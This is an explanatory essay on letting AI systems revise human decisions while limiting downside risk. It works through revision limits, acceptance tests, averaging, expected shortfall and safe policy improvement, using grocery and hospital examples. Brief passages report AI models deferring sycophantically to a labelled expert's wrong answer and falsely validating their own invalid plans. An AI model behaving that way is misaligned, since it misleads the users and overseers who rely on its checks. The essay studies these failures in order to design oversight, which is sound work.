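# AI revision of human decisions as a limit on downside risk, compared with AI deciding alone

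## What does it mean for an AI to revise a human decision?

In human-anchored revision, a person makes a decision first, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system then proposes or makes changes to it. The person's decision is the anchor because the AI starts from it. An autonomous decision is one that the AI produces and carries out without a prior human choice.

The case for having an AI start from a human decision assumes that experienced people tend to make safe but suboptimal choices, which almost never lead to disaster but produce worse results than the best available choice. An AI system with more data may find that better choice. It may also make a mistake that no experienced person would make, particularly if it has a misspecified objective, meaning a goal that omits or distorts part of what its users care about. The argument is that if the system has to start from the human choice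 and improve on it, the result should not be much worse than what the person would have achieved alone, and it can still be better. How much of this is true depends on exactly what "revise" means.

In an invented example, the buyer for a small grocery orders strawberries every evening for the next day. If she orders too few trays, the shelf is empty by noon and customers go elsewhere, and if she orders too many, the surplus rots. She usually orders what sold on the same day last week, plus a little more if the forecast is sunny. This habit is a baseline policy because it covers a whole class of cases, and a new ordering rule has to beat it. The anchor is the single order she writes down on a given evening. The shop also has an AI system with several years of sales and weather records. The system can pick up patterns she misses, while she knows things that aren't in the records, such as that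 the council will close the road outside on Thursday. If the system's goal is the day's profit, its objective is misspecified, because that figure leaves out the future sales lost when a customer finds an empty shelf and never returns.

### Four arrangements

In human-anchored revision, the buyer writes down her order and the system can then revise it. Alternatively, the buyer can order alone, the system can order directly from the supplier without her, or the system can first recommend a number, which she accepts or overrides.

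In *Five Degrees of Separation*, a set of four studies with medical professionals, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compare protocols that closely match these. They class the human-first version as "inhibition" because the person must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Earlier experiments summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people who decided first relied less on wrong AI recommendations, but worked more slowly and felt less confident than people who saw the AI's recommendation first.

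Researchers have studied AI-first sequences far more. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles. The AI's answer appeared together with the case in 67 of their 131 interaction sequences, and the person judged first in 28. Even in those 28, the AI usually showed its own answer for the person to consider, rather than changing the person's decision. When one party did edit the other's output, the user typically edited the AI's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most of the experimental evidence therefore concerns AI advice, and it applies only partly to a system that changes the person's decision itself.

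### How far, on what evidence, and who settles it

Two systems that use human-anchored revision can differ greatly, partly because of the revision limit, which is how far the AI may move the decision from the anchor. The grocery might let its system change an order by at most a fifth. A limit of zero would in effect leave the buyer to order alone, while having no limit would let the system choose any number, with her order as just one input. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews ways for a system to adjust how much it relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It calls the range of options open to the model "latitude" and requires that something other than the model enforce it. This requirement is easy to skip, because instructing the AI to stay within a fifth of the order can look like enough. To enforce the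 limit, the ordering software has to reject anything outside that range.

A limit on how far the AI can move a decision works for quantities, such as trays of fruit. A radiologist's reading of a scan as normal or abnormal has no halfway point, so the limit has to list the permitted changes instead. It might let the AI change "normal" to "look again" but never "abnormal" to "normal".

People use "AI review" to describe both tools that only flag errors and systems that rewrite the decision. A flagging tool marks an order as unusually high but doesn't change the number. It can cause harm only by influencing the buyer, since a false alarm may put her off a good order and the absence of an alarm may reassure her about a bad one. A system that rewrites the order can introduce a new error directly. Much commercial software falls between the two. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky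 and Wang, 2024) gives the example of ClearRead Xray, which offers radiologists a diagnosis after they have made their own first reading and leaves the final reading to them.

An acceptance test allows a revision only if there is strong enough evidence that it improves on the human decision. If the evidence is weak or balanced, the human decision stands. How well the test works depends heavily on what counts as evidence. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote plans for stacking blocks and then judged whether its own plans were valid. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones, so an acceptance test based on its judgement would have blocked very few plans. A separate program checked each plan against the rules of the task, and its results did not depend on how reliable GPT-4 was. The grocery has no such program because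 nobody can verify tomorrow's demand tonight. It would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the system's record on past days.

An acceptance test can also account for the time a change takes. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, and that contradictions take up the expert's time. Their system therefore gives advice only when the expected improvement justifies the interruption.

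Finally, the last word, meaning the right to settle the final decision, may belong to the person, the AI or a fixed rule. An example using the formulas of Cabitza and colleagues shows how this choice can affect accuracy. Suppose people judge 75% of cases correctly, the AI judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. If the AI always has the last word and no limit binds it, the final accuracy is 80%, and the person's first decision contributes nothing. If the person has the last word, the two agree on the right answer in 60% of cases (0.75 × 0.80) and disagree in 35%. A person who settles three in five of those disagreements correctly reaches 81% accuracy. One who settles only half of them correctly reaches 77.5%, which is worse than the AI alone.

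A fixed rule can do better than either. Cabitza and colleagues tested one they call displacement, in which a second person settles each disagreement between the AI and the first person, who never sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes much the same procedure. With the numbers above, it gives 86.25%, which is probably too high because the same cases tend to mislead different people.

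### Averages and tails

The claim about human starting points is mainly about downside risk, meaning the probability and size of very bad outcomes, rather than accuracy, which is an average. The table shows results in dollars for two invented arrangements, each covering 1,000 decisions.

| Result of a decision | Cases under Steady | Cases under Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 120 | 0 | 980 |
| Gain of 110 | 900 | 0 |
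| Gain of 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss of 880 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average of all cases** | **+100** | **+100** |
| **Average of the worst 5%** | **+10** | **−280** |
| **Average of the worst 1%** | **+10** | **−880** |

Someone comparing only the averages would be indifferent between the two. The last two rows give the expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in a stated worst share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proposed this measure for finance in *Expected Shortfall* as an alternative to value at risk, an older measure that gives the threshold for the worst cases but ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Value at risk is misleading here. The worst 5% of Volatile's cases are 50 decisions, with 20 large losses and 30 gains of 120. The mildest of the 50 is a gain of 120, so value at risk at the 5% level makes Volatile look safer than Steady, whose corresponding figure is a gain of 10.

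Some care is necessary when results come in lumps, as they do here. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned that definitions which agree for smooth distributions can then give different answers. BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, defines expected shortfall for bank regulation as the average of losses beyond value at risk. Read literally, that picks out only Volatile's 20 losses at the 5% level and gives −880. A version that holds up, set out in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), takes exactly the stated share of cases and splits a lump if it has to. Written for outcomes, so that a loss is a negative number, it is

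$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big(X\,\mathbf{1}_{\{X\le q\}}\big)+q\,\big(\alpha-P(X\le q)\big)\Big]$$

where $X$ is the outcome, $\alpha$ is the worst share and $q$ is the outcome at the edge of that share. The first term adds up everything at or below the edge, weighted by its probability, and the second takes back the part of the lump that lies outside the share. For Volatile at 5%, $q$ is 120, and the formula gives (100 + 120 × (0.05 − 1)) / 0.05 = −280. The same figure follows from averaging 20 losses of 880 with 30 gains of 120.

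Tails are also hard to observe. A trial of 100 decisions under Volatile has about a 13% chance of containing no loss at all (0.98 to the power of 100), which would make Volatile look better than Steady by about $20 a decision. Samani and Atkeson point out more generally that language models' errors can be large and rare, and that an estimate of the average error hides them.

### Better than the person, or better than both

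Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone. Complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, means that the person and AI together do better than either does alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) adds the term impairment for cases in which the AI's help makes the person's decisions worse.

A study can show augmentation without complementarity because the AI is better at the task than people are. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice made people much more accurate, but the AI alone was still more accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementarity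 because the combination beat both.

More often, researchers didn't measure how the AI performed alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone, and only 171 included a result for the AI alone. The other nine-tenths can show augmentation but can't show complementarity or rule it out. AI agents collected the comparisons, with small human audits, so the counts may be somewhat off, but they are very unlikely to be off by enough to change this conclusion. Leaving out the AI-only condition is reasonable where the AI can't act alone for legal or safety reasons, because augmentation is then the comparison that matters.

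Both meta-analyses compare mean performance, so they don't show whether a combination has a better or worse expected shortfall than the person or the AI alone. For human-anchored revision, expected shortfall matters at least as much as mean performance.

### The anchor and anchoring bias

Psychologists use "anchoring bias" to mean the tendency to stay too close to a first number, even an irrelevant one. The anchor in human-anchored revision is a deliberate design choice, but the two are easy to confuse because both can leave the final order close to the buyer's.

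A revision limit restricts the system's decision without changing its forecast, whereas anchoring bias distorts the forecast. Under a limit, the system may predict demand for 60 trays but order only 48. Unlike the limit, the bias has no stated size, and nobody can switch it off in the settings. The buyer's order may reflect real information, such as news of a closed road, and a good forecast should then move towards it. To separate information from bias, a tester could replace her order with a random number, tell the system that it is random, and see whether the forecast still shifts.

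Language models have a related weakness, deference, a tendency to endorse the choice they are shown instead of judging it. Researchers often call this sycophancy. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models that changed their answers moved strongly towards the answer of a person labelled an expert, even when the expert was wrong. A deferential system would return the buyer's order nearly unchanged, and nobody could tell from the order form whether the system had checked it.

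## Why would starting from a human choice limit the loss?

Showing an AI system a human decision limits the damage the system can do only if something ties the final decision to the person's. A revision limit, an acceptance test or an average of the two decisions can do this, but they protect against different things.

Suppose, with invented amounts, that the buyer orders 40 trays of strawberries and earns 80 dollars on the order. On most days the AI alone would order 60 trays and earn 100 dollars, because each of the 20 extra trays sells and adds 1 dollar. In a share $p$ of cases, the AI makes a gross error and orders about 595 trays, close to the 600 it would order if it added a zero to 60. Each surplus tray rots and costs 3.75 dollars, so the day ends with a loss of about 2,000 dollars.

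### Limiting the size of the change

Count a lower profit as a higher loss, and suppose that moving the order by one tray never adds more than $K$ to the loss. If the AI may move the order by at most $d$ trays, then

$$L(\text{revised order})\le L(\text{human order})+K\,d$$

because there are at most $d$ trays of change and each adds at most $K$. With a limit of one fifth, $d$ is 8. If $K$ is 3.75, the revision can cost the shop at most 30, and a day on which the buyer's own order would have earned 80 can't end below 50.

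Neither the AI's accuracy nor its objective appears in this formula. A system with a badly misspecified objective can still move the order by only 8 trays, so the bound is useful even when nobody knows what the system is optimising. But $K$ has to measure the loss that people care about. If it includes the future sales lost to an empty shelf, cutting the order by one tray may cost far more than 3.75.

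Mathematicians call $K$ a Lipschitz constant. The same inequality is the basis of SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that starts from settings known to be safe and looks for better ones, for example on robots or in deep brain stimulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a setting is worth at least $\ell$ and the lowest acceptable value is $h$, then every setting within a distance of $(\ell-h)/K$ is also safe. For the grocery, that distance is (80 − 50) / 3.75, or 8 trays. A manager can therefore choose the worst day the shop can accept and calculate the limit from that, instead of picking an arbitrary limit such as one fifth.

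$K$ is hard to find. Fiedler and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it by experiment when every trial has to be safe, because choosing safe trials already requires knowing $K$. It has to come from prior knowledge, and cautious people set it high. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), a worst-case value fixed beforehand is typically so large that it prevents the search from expanding. At a $K$ of 30, the grocery's floor of 50 would allow a change of only one tray.

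The bound also depends on a sound estimate of how good the starting point is. Programs that implement SafeOpt usually replace the proper margin of uncertainty with a rule of thumb. Fiedler and colleagues ran such a version 10,000 times on a test function, with $K$ set 10% above the function's steepest slope, and 2,862 runs violated the safety threshold. Because that $K$ was conservative, the rule of thumb probably caused the violations.

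### Testing each change

An acceptance test doesn't limit how far a revision can go. If the AI proposes a harmful change in a share $p$ of cases and the test misses a share $m$ of those, harmful changes reach the supplier in a share $mp$ of cases. If $p$ is 2% and the test catches nine in ten harmful changes, the rate falls from one order in 50 to one in 500, but each harmful change that gets through still loses 2,000.

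Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, built a test of this kind for learning from records of past decisions. Their method considers an action only if people took it at least a minimum number of times in the same situation, and if it did at least as well on average as existing practice. If no action qualifies, the method keeps existing practice. In one of their test problems, people usually take a safe but suboptimal action. A better action leads to many different situations, each rare in the data, and a third leads to bad outcomes. A rival method that penalises uncertainty did poorly on the worst 5% of results, even with fairly large datasets. It marked down the better action because each later situation was rare, even though the data contained many records of the action itself. Their method avoids this mistake because it counts how often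 people took the action, not how often each later situation occurred.

A minimum number of records is a weak defence against rare disasters, however, since a small sample can easily miss them. If an action ends in disaster 2% of the time and the minimum is 50 records, there is a 36% chance that those records include no disasters. Requiring 200 records brings that chance below 2%, but far fewer situations have that many, so the system can improve far fewer decisions.

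### Averaging the two judgments

The shop could also average the two orders, giving weight $w$ to the AI's and $1-w$ to the buyer's. The error of the result is

$$e=(1-w)\,e_H+w\,e_A$$

where $e_H$ is the buyer's error and $e_A$ the AI's. The AI's error shrinks by the factor $w$, but it has no ceiling. With a $w$ of 0.4, the shop orders 48 trays on a normal day and earns 88, exactly as it would if the limit of 8 trays held back an AI that wanted 60. On a day when the AI orders 595, the average is 262 trays and the shop loses about 750.

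Choosing at random between the two orders has the same weakness. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, survey methods that use unreliable predictions but still guarantee worst-case performance. One method follows the prediction with some probability and a safe rule otherwise. They note that if the loss from following the prediction has no limit, neither does the loss from the mixture, however rarely it follows the prediction.

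When people revise their own decisions after seeing the AI's answer, nobody sets $w$ in advance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first estimated the percentage of tumour cells on their own and then saw an AI's estimate. They moved their final answers about halfway towards the AI's, an average weight of 0.51, and gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. A buyer would presumably notice an order of 595 trays, but half of a 15-tray error could easily end up in the final order.

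Averaging is better suited to ordinary errors, because the buyer's and the AI's partly cancel. If neither party errs systematically in one direction, the variance of the combined error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e)=(1-w)^2\sigma_H^2+w^2\sigma_A^2+2w(1-w)\,\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A$$

where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two errors and $\rho$ is their correlation. Some weight on the AI reduces the variance whenever $\rho\,\sigma_A$ is smaller than $\sigma_H$. An AI whose typical error is twice the buyer's can therefore still help, provided the correlation is below 0.5.

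The size of the benefit depends heavily on $\rho$. If both typical errors are 10 trays and both orders get equal weight, independent errors would reduce the combined error to 7.1 trays. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, a 2025 model. It was 0.216 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. With those correlations, the grocery's combined error would be 7.8 and 9.9 trays, respectively. The ForecastBench correlation is probably high partly because the questions have yes-or-no answers, so everyone who gave an event a 30% chance errs in the same direction when it happens.

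A person who knows all the terms in the formula can choose a good $w$. Byun and Wilder ask what happens when the person doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If those predictions have at least some known minimum link to the truth and the two errors don't correlate positively, a small enough weight on the AI is certain to help. Otherwise, help is certain only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

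where $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the errors, $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth $\theta$, and the fraction is the share of noise in the person's prediction $\phi_H$. For an expert whose predictions are only one-tenth noise, the overlap in errors has to stay below a tenth of $\delta$. The better the person is, the harder the condition is to meet. Amin and colleagues reach a related result for information, finding that with high overlap it is never best to have a person decide with the AI's help.

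Byun and Wilder also tried to lower the correlation by changing the instructions to the model. Only one of 12 attempts turned a positive correlation negative, by asking the model for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. The mean squared error of the model's own forecasts rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, yet the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The gain is tiny, but it shows that the most accurate AI isn't always the most useful one to average with.

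### What the ordering example adds up to

The table compares the arrangements when the AI makes a gross error in 2% of cases. The comparison uses the optimistic assumption that the acceptance test catches nine in ten gross errors and blocks no good revisions.

| Arrangement | Normal day | Day with a gross AI error | Average | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
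| AI alone | 100 | −2,000 | 58 | −2,000 |
| Revision limit of 8 trays | 88 | 50 | 87.2 | 50 |
| Averaging, with weight 0.4 on the AI | 88 | −752 | 71.2 | −752 |
| Acceptance test | 100 | 80 or −2,000 | 95.4 | −336 |
| Revision limit and acceptance test | 88 | 80 or 50 | 87.8 | 74 |

The acceptance test has the highest average, but that average depends on how good the test is. A test as poor as GPT-4's check of its own block-stacking plans, which Samani and Atkeson describe, would leave the grocery with an average of about 64, well below what the buyer earns alone. The revision limit's average doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognise a bad order. Combining the test with the revision limit gives up most of the test's extra profit, but its worst 1% of results are better than those of any other arrangement involving the AI.

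If the rate of gross errors is $p$, the AI alone averages $100-2{,}100p$ and the limited revision averages $88-38p$. These are equal when $p$ is 12/2,062, or about 0.58%, which is one order in 172. If gross errors are rarer than that, the AI alone has the higher average, even before counting the cost of the buyer's time, but its worst case is still a loss of 2,000. At a $p$ of 0.5%, the AI alone averages 89.5 and the limited revision 87.8, but the worst 1% of orders average −950 with the AI alone and 69 with the limited revision.

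The shop wouldn't know whether its true rate of gross errors was above or below 0.58%. Two gross errors in a year of daily orders would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.07% and 2%. Over that range, the AI's average falls from 98.6 to 58, while the average under the revision limit changes by less than a dollar. A shop with a poor estimate of $p$ therefore has good reason to prefer the limit, even if it cares only about averages.

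The limited revision also does better on average than the buyer alone, as long as the AI errs in fewer than 21% of cases. On a bad day it does worse than she does (50 against 80), so it can still do harm.

A limit of 20 trays would suit this shop better than a limit of 8. The AI could then make every useful change and earn 100 on normal days, and a gross error would still leave a profit of 5. The average would be 98.1, higher than any in the table. A wide limit works well here because the useful change is 20 trays and the disastrous one is 555. A limit can't separate useful changes from disastrous ones when the disastrous ones are no larger.

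### Where the argument fails

The bound is relative to the human decision, so it gives little protection if that decision is dangerous. Suppose the buyer forgets that the shop is closed tomorrow and orders her usual 40 trays. All of them would rot, and the shop would lose 150. An AI that knows about the closure would order none, but the limit stops it at 32, so the shop still loses 120. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that human bias and error can amplify risk in some cases, as errors compound. Formal work often avoids this problem by assumption. *Careful Judge* (2026), for example, proposes a system that passes a case to a person when the AI's estimated risk is too high, and assumes that the person's answer is correct and causes no loss. SafeOpt similarly requires starting points already known to be safe. One remedy is to let the AI exceed the limit to reach a fallback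 that everyone agrees is safe, but ordering nothing qualifies only if an empty shelf is harmless.

A small change can also cross a threshold. If a patient takes 9 mg a day of a drug that becomes toxic above 10 mg, a limit of one fifth on changes permits 10.8 mg. If a bank lowers a customer's credit limit by 5%, the customer's balance may exceed the new limit, and the next payment fails. In the grocery's case, suppose the supplier's van holds 45 trays and a second van costs 60. An order of 48 needs the second van, and the supposed floor of 50 becomes a loss of 10. The jump of 60 between 45 and 46 trays makes $K$ unreasonably large, at least 60, and where the quantity is continuous, like a dose, no finite $K$ is large enough. The designer needs a separate rule against crossing the threshold, which requires knowing where it is.

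How well this limits the loss also depends on how the designer measures distance from the human choice. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe alters only one character, so a limit on the amount of edited text would allow it.

Repeated revisions can move the result far from the original human choice even when each one stays within the limit. After $n$ rounds that each start from the last result, the bound on the extra loss is $nKd$ instead of $Kd$. This can happen at the grocery because the buyer bases her order on what sold on the same day last week. If the system cuts 40 trays to 32 and the shop sells out, she will see sales of 32 and order about that many next time. Four cuts of a fifth bring the order down to about 16 trays, and her order is no longer an independent starting point. Measuring the limit from a fixed reference, such as her average order before the system arrived,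 would prevent this, although the reference goes out of date.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 language models make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity to the original after one such pair of edits and 80.9 after ten pairs. If it had lost the same proportion with every pair, it would have finished slightly lower, at about 72. Scores after one pair were a poor predictor of scores after ten. GPT-5 fell from 91.5 to 48.3, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1.

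These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Laban and colleagues also describe the errors as sparse but severe, so much of the damage came from a few bad edits rather than many slight ones. A good revision limit might have stopped some of those edits. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against letting a model revise its own output many times without a check, but weaker evidence that small permitted changes add up.

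Finally, the best option may be far from the human one. If a street festival raises the best order to 120 trays, and each extra tray still adds 1, the right order would earn 160. The limit holds the shop to 88. Raising the limit each time the system does well may not help, because bad options may lie between the human choice and the best one. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that SafeOpt can reach only safe settings that connect to its starting point through other safe settings. *BOATS* (2024) includes a demonstration with safe settings between 0.5 and 9 and again between 12.5 and 15. The algorithm started in the lower range and never found the best setting, which was 14.

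Baumann and colleagues avoid this problem by monitoring the machine during each trial and switching to a safe backup when trouble approaches. This lets their method try settings that might be unsafe. They tested it on a real pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced. The approach suits decisions that someone can still reverse when the first signs of trouble appear, so it wouldn't help much once a supplier has delivered the strawberries.

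### The price of a limit on loss

Unless every useful change is small, a tighter limit on loss also reduces the possible gain. For the grocery, letting the AI revise by one more tray can gain up to 1 on a good day and lose up to 3.75 on a bad one.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a standard puzzle. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, but doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule costs at most twice what the skier would have paid with hindsight. With a forecast, the skier picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, choosing a smaller number the more they trust the forecast. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on day $100\lambda$, and otherwise waits until day $100/\lambda$. The cost is then at most $1+\lambda$ times the hindsight cost if the forecast is exactly right, and at most $1+1/\lambda$ times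 the hindsight cost however wrong it is.

At a $\lambda$ of one half, the guarantee improves from 2 to 1.5 when the forecast is right but worsens from 2 to 3 when it is wrong. For example, a skier who expects a long season buys on day 50. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, when renting throughout would have cost 50. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the first guarantee approaches a perfect 1 and the second grows without bound. Apart from rounding, no deterministic rule can improve on both guarantees at once.

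*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that rules with the best possible pair of guarantees are brittle, meaning that they can perform poorly even when the forecast is nearly right. Zhao and colleagues connect this problem to one-way trading, in which a trader converts one currency into another as the rate changes, and note that the two guarantees don't necessarily control performance when the error is small. A revision limit on tray orders avoids this brittleness if the system orders what it forecasts, up to the limit. A forecast that is off by one tray then changes the order by at most one tray, at a cost of at most $K$.

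## What can be proved about departing from a human baseline?

A revision limit works whatever mistakes the AI makes, but someone has to know beforehand how much harm each unit of change can do. Often nobody knows, so the case for changing human decisions has to come from records of past ones. There may be too few records, so that a change looks better by luck, or they may measure an outcome other than the one people care about. Researchers have proved guarantees against both problems, though most concern a baseline policy rather than a single decision.

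### Adopting a rule only on strong evidence

In an invented example, a hospital's doctors decide which patients with a certain infection get a drug, and an AI system proposes a different rule. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a new policy safe if its true average performance is at least as good as the baseline's. Nobody can observe true performance directly. Safe policy improvement therefore estimates the gain from records that played no part in choosing the rule, and the hospital adopts the rule only if

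$$\hat g-z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}>0$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated average gain over the baseline, $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the estimates for individual patients, $n$ is the number of records and $z$ sets the level of confidence. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate of the gain. With a $z$ of 1.645, a rule that is no better than the doctors' practice passes at most about 5% of the time, provided that $n$ is large and future patients resemble past ones. If the rule fails, the doctors carry on as before.

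Suppose a rule seems to raise the recovery rate by 3 percentage points, and the spread is 50 points. The rule needs about 750 records to pass. If the system proposes five rules, any of them could pass by luck, so the hospital has to raise $z$ to 2.326 to keep the overall error rate at 5%. A rule with the same apparent gain then needs about 1,500 records.

The 5% is the chance that a bad rule passes, but the share of adopted rules that are bad can be much higher. If the system proposes 100 rules, of which 90 are very slightly worse than current practice and ten are real improvements, four or five of the worse rules will probably pass. If the test also detects half of the improvements, nearly half of the rules the hospital adopts will be slightly worse than current practice. Few of the adopted rules will do serious harm on average, because a much worse rule rarely passes.

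A test can also be too cautious. Petrik and colleagues criticise the common test that compares a pessimistic estimate for the new policy with an optimistic estimate for the baseline. Suppose the doctors' practice will cure between 50 and 70 patients in 100, depending on how severe the infection is next winter, and the new rule will always cure five more. The test compares 55 with 70 and rejects the rule. It would even reject the doctors' practice as a replacement for itself, because it would compare 50 with 70.

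Petrik and colleagues instead compare both policies under the same assumptions about the world. They look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi}\ \big[\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is average performance, $\pi_B$ is the baseline and $\xi$ runs over every model of the world that is compatible with the data. The baseline itself scores zero, so the solution never scores less, and it is safe as long as the true world is among the models. The solution is sometimes a random mixture. If one change gains 1 under one model and nothing under another, and a different change does the reverse, neither has a guaranteed gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip gains one half on average under both.

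However, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve every large case. Petrik and colleagues make it manageable by assuming that the effects of the baseline are known exactly. The assumption is reasonable when most of the records come from people following the baseline.

### Keeping the human decision where evidence is thin

Adopting or rejecting a whole rule wastes information when records are plentiful for some patients and scarce for others. Baseline bootstrapping handles each combination of situation and action separately. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) explains the method, which Laroche and others had introduced earlier. If a combination appears in the records fewer times than a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as people do in that situation.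 It can choose freely among the remaining actions.

For example, doctors might give a certain kind of patient drug A 70% of the time, drug B 20% and drug C 10%. If drug C has too few records, the new policy keeps giving it to 10% of these patients and can divide the other 90% between A and B in any proportion. A few good or bad results with C therefore can't change how often the policy uses it.

The theorem assumes a finite list of situations, each containing everything that matters for what happens next. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by no more than

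$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\hat G$$

where $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $\gamma$ is the weight on future results, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total result and $\hat G$ is the gain that the records predict. A higher threshold reduces the possible shortfall but leaves fewer decisions open to change.

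The formula is much too pessimistic to use for setting a threshold. For ten situations, three actions, a $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 5%, the square-root term exceeds $2V_{\max}$, the largest possible loss, unless the threshold is above about 11,000 records for each combination. Reducing the term to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ takes a threshold of about 4.5 million records. A hospital would have to use a far lower threshold and rely on the method's experimental results, which are encouraging. Simão and colleagues cite a benchmark on randomly generated problems in which baseline bootstrapping and a softer variant were the most reliable methods.

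Bootstrapping needs to know how often people take each action. Simão and colleagues prove that an estimate from the records is good enough, at the cost of adding

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

to the possible shortfall, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest result of a single step, $N$ is the number of recorded sequences of decisions and $\delta'$ is a further allowance for error. Human-anchored revision can avoid this cost. The doctor has already decided what to do for today's patient, so keeping the baseline just means leaving that decision alone. It also preserves anything the doctor noticed that isn't in the records.

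In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2026, first released October 2025), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues let a policy treat, not treat, or abstain. Their algorithm finds the rule that did best on half of the training records and collects all the rules that did nearly as well. The policy abstains where one of these disagrees with the best rule, because the records probably can't settle the question there. The algorithm then uses the other half of the records to choose among the resulting policies. An abstention earns a small bonus $p$ on top of what a coin flip would earn, and a larger $p$ makes the policy abstain more often.

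Up to a constant factor, the policy falls short of the best rule without abstentions by at most

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ measures how flexible the set of allowed rules is, and has to be finite, and $\kappa$ is the smallest chance that any patient had of getting either option. The theorem also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, who got the drug was effectively random. Four times as many records cut the shortfall to roughly a quarter. Without the bonus, they only cut it to about half.

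The bonus is used only for learning. In a hospital, abstaining would yield only what the doctors achieve. To make the policy safe relative to the doctors, Sawarni and colleagues therefore replace every abstention with the baseline decision and apply the confidence test to fresh records. They repeat this for several values of $p$, using a stricter $z$ to account for the repeated tests, and adopt the first policy that passes.

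In more than 2,000 repetitions on simulated data, with five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, the method adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 records or more, it found improvements more often than the rival methods, and the policies it adopted gained more on average. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than testing the single best rule, probably because dividing the records so many times left too few for each step. The simulation was designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, which hospital records may not meet.

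Some decisions unfold over time, so a system can hand control back partway through. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts with a conservative policy that is safe but suboptimal. Before each step, the system makes a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes its preferred action and then lets the conservative policy finish. If that estimate plus the harm so far is within a fixed budget, the system takes the action. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over.

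Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode, including while the system is still learning. They assume that the conservative policy meets the budget on its own, that the world changes smoothly at a known maximum rate with normally distributed noise, and that the system's margins of error contain the true values. An absolute limit on harm has an advantage over one set relative to the baseline, but the system can meet it only because the conservative policy already does.

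### What the doctor knows and the records leave out

If a doctor knows things about a patient that aren't in the records, that is a good reason to start from the doctor's decision, but it also undermines the assumption that treatment in the records was effectively random.

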